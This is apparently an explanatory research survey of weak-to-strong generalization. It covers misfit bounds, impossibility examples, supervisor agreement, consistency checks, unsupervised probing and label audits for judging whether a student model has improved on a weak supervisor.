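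Xu and colleagues compared the two losses on two datasets of human and AI preferences, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss gave higher accuracy in only one of six pairings. On a dataset covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised accuracy in all six, by 0.04 to 1.7 points. The two largest gains came with the largest student, a 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the harmlessness data was already 93% to 96% with ordinary training, which left less room for improvement.

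Reinforcing a student's own answers can also prevent it from learning what the supervisor was meant to teach. In an experiment from *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a strong model was supposed to adopt the supervisor's style without losing accuracy. The researchers couldn't change the loss of the commercial model they were training, so they approximated such a change by giving each training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. Accuracy improved, but the student adopted less of the style.

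#### Why confidence then says less about copying

A student trained with this loss is confident partly because the loss rewards confidence. In the example with random errors, the student's confidence is 0.8 after ordinary training. With a weight of 0.75, the average target becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 = 0.95, so the student's confidence rises by 15 points with no change in its answers and no new evidence for them. The student that copies errors on long texts stays at almost 1. The gap in confidence between a student that has learned the task and one that has learned a systematic error therefore shrinks from 20 points to 5. Overconfidence is also no longer linked to copied mistakes, because the student is no longer calibrated to the weak labels.

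Other losses can have an even stronger effect. Xu and colleagues show theoretically that lower entropy in the student's predictions favors improvement over the supervisor, and they recommend reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and label. For a soft label of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts 0.6, but reverse cross-entropy is lowest when it predicts 1. This can help accuracy. When the researchers moved the supervisor's probabilities close to 0.5, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse. But if a student learns to predict 1 whether the label is 0.6 or 0.9, its confidence no longer shows how sure the supervisor was.

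A related method, reverse KL, makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's most confident predictions. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) justifies this by arguing that the main choices of a supervisor fine-tuned on ground truth are reliable. That argument is weakest when the supervisor is confidently wrong, because the student would learn those mistakes.

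A developer who wants the accuracy gains could train a second copy of the strong model with ordinary cross-entropy and use it only to study confidence. Its probabilities would show which of the supervisor's answers are easy to predict, and so which mistakes a student could learn, but not whether the student in use has learned them.

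## Can unlabeled data show whether the student has improved on its supervisor?

Without correct answers, a developer can still measure the misfit, which is how far the student's outputs are from the supervisor's on new questions. For yes-or-no answers it can be the share of questions on which the two disagree, and for numerical answers it is usually the average squared difference. A student can't improve on its supervisor without some misfit, and under certain assumptions the misfit shows how large the improvement is. But one of those assumptions concerns the correct answers, so a developer can't check it with unlabeled data.

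### When misfit measures the improvement

The main result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They consider models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measure every error as an average squared difference. Their theorem is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The gain, meaning the fall in error from supervisor to student, is therefore at least as large as the misfit.

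In the earlier map analogy, the supervisor had a squared error of 5, and the student, which had to stay on the road, had a squared error of 1, a gain of 4. The student stopped 2 miles south of the supervisor, so the misfit was also 2² = 4. A developer could measure the misfit without knowing where on the road the correct point was.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is the squared difference.
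- The functions the student could learn form a convex set. This means that if it could learn either of two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. The assumption holds when a developer trains only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not when training changes every layer.
- The student learns whichever of these functions is closest to the supervisor over all inputs, not only over the training examples.
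- The true function is one that the student could learn.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose errors can follow any pattern.

The proof treats the supervisor g, the student s and the true function f as points in space. The student is the closest available point to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains f, every point on the straight line from s to f is also available. Moving a small fraction t of the way along that line changes the squared distance to the supervisor by:

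t² × |f − s|² + 2t × ⟨f − s, s − g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. The change can't be negative, because s was already the closest point. When t is tiny, the first term is much smaller than the second, so the average product can't be negative either. The supervisor's error is:

|g − f|² = |s − f|² + |g − s|² + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩

The first term on the right is the student's error, and the second is the misfit. The third is at least zero, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. This extends Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle whose angle at s is 90 degrees or more. If the student can learn any linear function of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

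Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and a student that can't quite represent the truth. This version adds error terms, one of which grows with the square root of the ceiling model's error, so even a ceiling error of 0.01 could change the result by about 0.1.

In their simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even when the student couldn't represent the task perfectly. The two also matched well on three datasets of molecular properties, where small two-layer models supervised a much larger one.

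Among students trained by different supervisors, the theorem suggests choosing the one with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. This rule picked the best of eight students on two of the three molecular datasets. On one of those two, all eight students had a higher error than the theorem's limit. The best student had an error of 1.07 against a limit of 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions can't have held exactly. The rule also requires the supervisor's error, which a developer can't calculate without ground truth.

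### When the same misfit means a loss

Charikar and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The labels were now nearly correct, and the student couldn't represent the task well, so its departures from the labels were mostly mistakes. The plots of gain against misfit became mirror images of the earlier ones, so a misfit of 0.2 that would have meant a gain of about 0.2 before the swap would have meant a loss of about 0.2 after it.

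Using the larger model as the student does not always prevent this. The same reversal occurred with the larger network as the student when the researchers pretrained both networks on much less data. The larger network had then learned the worse representation of the task, which a developer could not have known from its size.

Real datasets produced a milder version of the problem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a broad family of losses that includes the cross-entropy used for classification. Unlike in ordinary training, the student has to minimize reverse KL, because the proof works only in that direction. It also has to be a weighted average of many simple classifiers, because the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. With k classifiers in the average,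 the guaranteed gain falls short of the misfit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The guarantee covers cross-entropy loss but not accuracy.

They tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, and AlexNet to supervise two newer vision models on two image datasets. Students with more misfit had lower loss, as the theory suggests. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so a developer who used misfit to measure the improvement would have overestimated it.

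Mulgund and Pabbaraju trace much of the mismatch between gain and misfit to the assumption that the student can represent the true function. Students trained on ground truth still had a substantial loss, so they could not represent the correct answers. When the researchers measured errors against the ceiling model's predictions instead of the correct answers, gain and misfit matched much better. Making this correction requires training a ceiling model, which some developers can't do.

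Xu and colleagues avoid the assumptions about convexity and the true function by averaging over many possible training runs. In their version, the gain is at least the misfit minus a residual. The residual is the distance from the student's answers to the truth, multiplied by the distance from the student's answers to the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Measuring the first distance requires ground truth, and they note that the average supervisor generally can't be computed in practice. They prove that in one kind of regression the residual disappears as the student grows while the misfit doesn't, so a large enough student is sure to improve on its supervisor. Outside such cases, a developer can't tell whether the residual is smaller than the misfit.

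### Predicting the student's error from representations

Another label-free approach compares the two models before any weak-to-strong training. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from each model's representation of an input, the list of numbers it computes internally. For n inputs, they make a table K of how similar each pair of representations is, and calculate:

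P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and β reflects how strongly training favors simple solutions. Applied to a list of n answers, P keeps the patterns that the model can easily express and shrinks the rest. Their theorem is:

distance from student to ceiling model ≈ |P_student × (I − P_supervisor) × y|² / n

The list y contains the correct answers. Multiplying it by (I − P_supervisor) leaves the supervisor's error, the part of y it fails to learn. Multiplying the result by P_student keeps the part of that error that the student can express and will therefore copy.

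Xue and colleagues remove the correct answers from the formula by calculating the largest copied error that any answers of a given overall size could produce. If this maximum is low, the student should come close to its ceiling whatever the correct answers are. A high maximum shows only that the student would do badly on some possible task, which may not be the task at hand.

They tested whether this number predicts students' errors on eight datasets, each time keeping the student fixed and changing the supervisor. On three molecular datasets, the supervisors were 150 small transformers. On two datasets of moral judgments, they were 22 models that turn text into lists of numbers. On three of the language datasets from the OpenAI experiments, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B, and training changed all of the student's layers, which the theory doesn't cover. The number was strongly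 correlated with the student's error in all three groups. It also predicted the error among the smaller language models, where the supervisor's size predicted it poorly.

For the Qwen experiment, the researchers tried 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best result. Selecting it requires the students' true errors, so it isn't fully label-free. The worst settings still gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, which better indicates what a developer without ground truth could expect.

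A correlation of 0.6 would help a developer choose between supervisors. It wouldn't show whether any of the students had improved on their supervisors, because the method predicts the student's error, not whether that error is lower than the supervisor's. The method also requires the supervisor's internal representations, which nobody can obtain when the supervisor is a person.

### Two tasks that unlabeled data cannot distinguish

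Li and Cai show that the difficulty isn't specific to any of these methods. Their two cases mentioned earlier have the same unlabeled evidence, but the student improves in one and gets worse in the other.

Each input consists of three independent numbers, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so its best approximation of the supervisor's answer is 2u + z. The true answer is u/2 + v in the first world and −u/2 − v in the second.

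| | u | z | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth in the first world | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth in the second world | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |

Because the three numbers are independent, the average squared difference between two rows is the sum of the squared differences in each column. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, since the supervisor and student differ only in v.

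In the first world, the supervisor's error is 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 and the student's is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25. The student's gain is −1 because it dropped v, which the supervisor had right. In the second world, the supervisor's error is 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 and the student's is 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25. The student's gain is 3 because v pointed the wrong way and the student dropped it. The ceiling model has an error of 1 in both worlds. PGR would be −0.44 in the first world and 0.29 in the second if it were computed with squared error instead of accuracy.

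A developer could collect unlimited inputs, ask the supervisor about all of them and train any number of other students. None of this would help, because the correct answers don't affect any of it. Any test for improvement must therefore return "improved" with the same probability in both worlds. If it does so 80% of the time, it is wrong 80% of the time in the first world, where the student hasn't improved, and 20% of the time in the second, where it has. Every test is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, which is no better than a coin toss.

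One objection is that the supervisor in this example is very bad. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.25, which is less than the supervisor's error in either world. In the second world, the supervisor's answers tend to have the wrong sign. A developer who had trained the supervisor on ground truth would have good reason to rule out both worlds.

Li and Cai answer this with another example. The truth is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. The supervisor can use only u, so the best answer it can give is u, which it has learned. Its error is 5 in both worlds, better than the 6 it would get by always answering 0. The student can represent only multiples of u − v + 2z, so it learns (u − v + 2z)/6. Its error is 4.83 in the first world, 0.17 lower than the supervisor's, and 7.5 in the second, 2.5 higher. The misfit is 0.83 in both worlds, so even a developer who knew the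 exact errors of the supervisor and the ceiling model couldn't tell whether the student had improved.

These examples use squared loss and students that learn linear functions, but the same problem arises with any kind of model, because unlabeled data is consistent with many possible sets of correct answers. Developers usually have some idea of which answers are plausible, and they would have to rely on it to judge whether the student has improved.

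### What a developer would have to know

When the student can learn any linear function of its features, as in the first example, its gain is:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (truth × what the student dropped)

Every quantity here except the average can be measured without ground truth. In the first example, where the student dropped v, the average is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first world and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

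If the developer knows that the student can represent the truth, the average is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as Charikar and colleagues found. For example, if the truth is changed to u/2 or −u/2, the gain is 1 in both worlds.

A limit on the ceiling model's error, which measures how much of the truth the student can't represent, may also be enough. By the formula above, a student of this kind must have improved if its misfit is more than four times the ceiling model's error. In the first example both are 1, so the gain could be anywhere from −1 to 3. With the same misfit, a ceiling error below 0.25 would have guaranteed an improvement. Xue and colleagues suggest that a superhuman model could plausibly be close to perfect if trained on correct answers, which would make the ceiling error tiny, but the developer would have to assume this.

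Knowing how the supervisor learned can help too. If a supervisor gives the best possible answer from known features, the developer can learn from its answers the part of the truth that those features capture. In the second example, the student also uses z, and the supervisor's answers contain no information about z. If the student ignored z, its gain would be the same in both worlds and the developer could calculate it. But nobody has such an exact description of how people's judgments depend on the truth.

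*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) makes assumptions about the strong model instead. It assumes that the model answers each question by first settling on a hidden concept, such as the kind of task it has been given, and that alignment changes only how often the model uses each concept. Under these assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model revises the labels first. A third procedure, which combines weak labels with the original model's outputs, does converge to the correct answers. However, it requires knowing the mathematical form of the link between each concept and the questions and answers, and Somerstep and colleagues describe it as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

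Unlabeled data can't confirm assumptions like these. With a set of audited labels, the developer could estimate the missing average directly instead of relying on the assumptions.

### Agreement among several supervisors

A developer with several supervisors can compare their answers. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 uses such comparisons to estimate each supervisor's error rate without knowing the correct answers. It requires the supervisors' errors to be independent, so that one supervisor's mistake on a question does not make another's more likely.

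The simplest case has three supervisors and yes-or-no questions. If their accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a₁₂ is how often the first two agree, then:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second supervisors agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first supervisor's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the second and third. The developer has to assume that the supervisors are right more often than wrong, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

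Now suppose all three give the same answer for a common reason on one question in ten and behave as before on the rest. Agreement rises to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. The true accuracies are 91%, 82% and 73% if the shared answers are right, and 81%, 72% and 63% if they come from a shared misconception. The formula gives about 90%, 83% and 74% in both cases.

Li and Cai prove a similar result for numerical answers. Disagreements between supervisors show how each one's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average error itself. If the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, their answers would be unchanged, so comparing those answers can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share.

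Adding a second supervisor to the first two-world example doesn't help either. If the new supervisor answers −2u + z − v, its student gains 3 in the first world and loses 1 in the second, the reverse of the original student's results. In each world, one student has improved on its supervisor and the other has become worse, but the developer can't tell which.

Li and Cai also consider when unlabeled data could help choose weights for supervisors. Each supervisor's errors must be unrelated to the answers of students trained by the others, which isn't quite the same as the supervisors having independent errors. With at least three supervisors, unlabeled data would then determine the best weights except for one unknown number, but it still wouldn't show whether any student had improved on its supervisor.

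Independence is also unlikely in practice. People share misconceptions, and Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both miss a question, they often choose the same wrong answer. The method suits a student even less, because the student learned from one of the supervisors being compared.

The formula can greatly overestimate the accuracy of a student that copies its supervisor's mistakes, as students A and B from the earlier example show. Both are right 78.5% of the time, but A copies far more of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a developer compares each student with its supervisor and an independent model that is 80% accurate. The formula estimates B's accuracy at 88% and A's at 99.6%. The estimate for A is higher because the formula counts A's frequent agreement with the supervisor as evidence that both are right.

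### What a misfit near zero does establish

If the misfit on new questions is close to zero, the student is reproducing its supervisor's answers and can't have improved on it much, whatever the correct answers are. For yes-or-no questions, the student's accuracy can't differ from the supervisor's by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If a student agrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 98% of questions, its accuracy is between 68% and 72%, and it repeats at least 93% of the supervisor's mistakes.

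For squared error, the corresponding rule is:

|√(student's error) − √(supervisor's error)| ≤ √misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.0001, the student's error must be between 0.240 and 0.260.

The rule becomes uninformative as misfit grows. Student A agrees with its supervisor on 84.5% of questions, so if the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 54.5% to 85.5%.

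Misfit, like agreement, is informative only on questions the student wasn't trained on. Xue and colleagues construct a case in which the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's misfit on the training examples is almost zero. The student fits the weak labels partly by using many minor features that are random noise and have almost no effect on new inputs. On new inputs, its error is only 0.16 and its misfit is 0.24, which is exactly its improvement over the supervisor.

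## Can consistency checks or a model's internals reveal that it is predicting the supervisor?

Besides comparing the student with its supervisor, a developer without ground truth can check whether the student's answers are consistent with each other. A statement and its negation can't both be true. If reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A. A team has to get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so winning can't be more likely than getting through the group stage. If the student's answers break one of these rules, at least one of them is wrong.

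### What a contradiction shows

Suppose a student is asked whether reply A is better than reply B, and it gives "yes" a probability of 80%. The developer then swaps the replies and asks whether B is better than A. To be consistent, the student should give 20%, but it gives 50%, so the two probabilities add up to 130%. Whatever the right probability is, the two answers must be off by at least 30 points in total, but the check doesn't show which is further off.

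With plain answers, contradictions put limits on accuracy. Suppose the developer asks about 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the student contradicts itself on 200 of them, perhaps by choosing whichever reply comes first. If there are no ties, exactly one of the two answers is right in each of those 200 pairs. Of the 2,000 answers, at least 200 are therefore right and at least 200 are wrong, so the student's accuracy is between 10% and 90%. In general, if v is the share of pairs with contradictory answers:

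v / 2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − v / 2

A student that never contradicts itself gets a perfect result on this check, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Consistency tests of strong models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such rules to models that people can't easily grade. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% once Black played the move that Leela recommended.

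These failures were rare, and giving Leela eight times as much search made them three to six times rarer. A method designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a developer who samples questions at random may miss most of the serious contradictions in a strong model.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question and its negation, strong violations fell from 53% of cases with GPT-3.5 to 11% with GPT-4. They fell only from 69% to 59% on a harder check based on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A)P(B|A) to equal P(B)P(A|B). This check was also stricter, because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reached the threshold. Still, the much smaller improvement suggests that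 complicated checks may keep revealing errors after a model has learned to pass simple ones.

A second project, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. The researchers asked forecasting systems built on several language models about events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and make a profit whoever wins.

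Across forecasters, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The error rate on a general knowledge exam had weaker correlations with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. The simple negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to have more of both. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

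When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules, neither its accuracy nor its results on other rules reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations between paraphrases of the same question rose from 13% to 17%. A forecaster can pass three of the ten checks in the 2024 project by answering 50% to everything. Passing a check is much weaker evidence once a developer has trained the student to pass it.

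### When the supervisor is consistent too

None of these tests involved a student trained on weak labels. A more basic objection to using them on such a student is that a good simulator of its human supervisor would contradict itself only where the supervisor does.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be the man's. Swapping the order of the posts never changed their answers, but only 60% of the answers were right. A student that predicted these people perfectly would pass every swap check and still be wrong 40% of the time.

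The earlier example shows how much of a supervisor's error such a check can expose. Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of the 2,000 questions correctly and contradicts itself on 200 of the 1,000 pairs. It makes 600 mistakes. Each contradictory pair contains one of them, which accounts for 200. The other 400 come from 200 pairs on which it is wrong in both orders, and no swap will reveal those. If p is the supervisor's accuracy, the share of its mistakes that fall in contradictory pairs is:

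v / (2 × (1 − p))

Here that is 0.2 / 0.6, or a third. For the readers of the blog posts it is zero.

The supervisor's contradictions also have to follow a pattern if they are to distinguish a simulator from a student that has learned the task. For example, a student can learn a supervisor's habit of favoring whichever reply comes first. A student that predicts this supervisor should contradict itself on many of the same 200 pairs, in the same direction, while one that has learned the task should do so on few of them. If the supervisor's contradictions come from lapses of attention, the student will average them out and become more consistent than its supervisor, even if it copies every systematic error.

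So the swap check is most useful when the supervisor contradicts itself often and predictably, which the developer can measure by asking it about each pair in both orders. The check is less useful if the developer has already removed the contradictions by averaging the two answers. Even when the check works well, a student that answers consistently where the supervisor contradicts itself could be choosing the wrong reply both times.

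Supervisors who pass the swap check may fail harder consistency checks. For example, people who never contradict themselves about a pair of blog posts could still give inconsistent conditional probabilities, as GPT-4 did. The developer could then look for these contradictions in the student too.

### Searching the activations for the truth

A student's answers may copy its supervisor's mistakes while its activations still contain the information needed for a better answer. A year before the OpenAI experiments, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to look for such information without ground truth.

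1. Turn each question into two statements with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. This removes much of the difference that comes only from the final word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. The model itself doesn't change.
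5. Answer each question by averaging the probability of the "Yes" statement with one minus the probability of the "No" statement.

The probe learns by minimizing this loss, averaged over all questions:

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

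Across ten datasets and five language models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on ground truth reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy, though they also suggest a way to choose without labels.

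A test closer to weak-to-strong training used prompts that put wrongly answered questions before each new one to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The model's activations still contained better answers than the ones it gave. The other models mostly resisted the misleading examples, so this evidence comes from a single model.

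### Many features fit the same conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth. For example, a probe could track whether the question has more than ten words. For long questions it would give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, and for short questions the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the probe satisfies both conditions and the loss is zero, even though it measures only length.

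The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, or training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance.

In a test with a more realistic distraction, the prompt described Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the model had to infer her view of each new example. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's view here too, and only their random starting point determined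 which ones did.

A supervisor could easily take Alice's place. A consistent person's beliefs satisfy the same rules as the truth, and training on weak labels teaches the student to predict one such set of beliefs, the supervisor's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules won't solve this, because strong models can simulate what other people believe. They acknowledge that when Alice's opinion appeared in the prompt, the probe may have detected only whether two words matched, without tracking any belief.

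*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distractions like these by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, so that a prominent feature such as "Banana" no longer dominates. Canavan and colleagues tried this method on some of their own harder datasets in 2026 and still considered the problem difficult.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues add a second requirement to consistency. In their method, internal coherence maximization, a pretrained model labels a whole dataset itself, and the labels should be easy for the model to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is:

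score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. The search keeps the new labels if the score rises, but if the score falls, it keeps them only with a probability that shrinks as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

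| Accuracy on | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

On the task in the last row, where people scored 60%, the model did about 20 points better without seeing any human labels, so the knowledge was already in the model and human judgments weren't needed to bring it out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. However, these scores came from another model's reward scores.

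Since this method uses no weak labels, the model can't learn a supervisor's mistakes from them. A developer could train one copy of a strong model this way and another on weak labels, and look at where they disagree. The disagreements would suggest where the weak labels had changed the answer, but not which answer was right. A misconception common in the pretraining text could appear in both copies.

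#### Why it may not work on harder tasks

The method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method's labels were no better than guesses, because nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

Later work suggests that the elaborate search isn't essential. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared it with simpler methods, including one that repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples. According to Canavan and colleagues, this method produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods succeed when the probabilities the pretrained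 model assigns closely match the process that generated the data. For a task that nobody can grade, a developer would have to assume this match.

Canavan and colleagues tested the simpler labeling method and several kinds of probe on data chosen to be less favorable to them. In one test, each math problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This agreement, the tested feature most like a supervisor's opinion, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the features most salient to the model seem to disrupt the methods most.

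Even when the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about math. Combining several probes, or adding a few easy examples with known answers, only partly solved these problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a task without ground truth, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

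### Better answers inside a student trained on weak labels

The most direct evidence about the internals of weak-to-strong students comes from OpenAI's experiments. Burns and colleagues measured how easily a linear probe could read the correct answers from a strong model's final activations, and averaged the results over some of their language tasks.

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
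| Probe on the original strong model, using ground truth | 72% |
| Strong model on weak labels, then a probe using ground truth | 78% |
| Whole strong model on ground truth | 82% |

Training on the weak labels closed 6 points of the 10-point gap between the first probe and the fully trained model. It made the correct answers easier to read even though some of the labels were wrong. Flawed labels may be enough for the model to bring the relevant knowledge together in its last layer.

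The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students trained on weak labels. A student's outputs may therefore copy mistakes that a developer could correct using its activations. But this comparison favors the probe, because it learned from correct answers and the student didn't. The rise from 72% to 78% is more informative, since both probes learned from correct answers.

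The 78% result required ground-truth labels. A developer without them would have to find the right direction in the activations by some other means, such as contrast-consistent search. The student's own answer is also a linear function of its final activations, so the activations contain at least two candidate directions: the one the student uses, which may follow the supervisor, and the one the second probe found. Both could satisfy the consistency rules.

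A developer could at least compare an unsupervised probe's answers with the weak labels on new questions. If the two almost always match, the probe has probably found the supervisor's opinion, or the supervisor is nearly always right. If they often differ, the probe has found something else, which could be the truth or an irrelevant feature like "Banana". Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong students, and it remains unclear which direction an unsupervised probe would usually find in one.

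## How far do a few trusted labels go?

A few hundred audited labels are often enough to show whether a student has improved on its supervisor, which unlabeled data can't show. If student and supervisor give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. To measure the student's gain, a developer therefore needs correct answers only for the questions on which the two disagree.

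### Auditing the disagreements

On a two-class task, exactly one of the two models is right in each disagreement. If p is now the share of disagreements in which the student is right, then:

gain = disagreement rate × (2p − 1)

Student A from the earlier example disagrees with its supervisor on 155 of 1,000 questions and is right on 120 of those, or 77.4%. Its gain is 0.155 × 0.548, which is 8.5 points.

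The developer can measure the disagreement rate precisely on a large set of questions without ground truth. Only p requires audited labels. With 200 randomly chosen disagreements, the standard error of the gain is about 0.9 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 6.7 to 10.3 points. If the developer instead audited 200 questions from the whole set, only about 31 would be disagreements, and the standard error would be 2.7 points. Matching the precision of the first audit would take about 1,760 labels from the whole set.

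Student B has the same gain but is harder to audit. It disagrees with the supervisor on 295 questions and is right on 64.4% of them, so 200 labels give a standard error of 2.0 points. The developer would need about 950 labels to match the precision of the audit of A. Both audits give an estimated gain of about 8.5 points, although A copies far more of the supervisor's mistakes.

With more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then the disagreement rate multiplied by the difference between the student's accuracy and the supervisor's on the examples where they disagree.

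McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers, uses the same idea and counts only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* applies it to software that searches medical records. The full system correctly identified 40 overdose cases that a language model alone missed, and the language model identified none that the full system missed. When the full system was compared with a third version, there were no cases that only one of them got right. The test can't show how many cases both versions got wrong.

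### Mistakes that student and supervisor share

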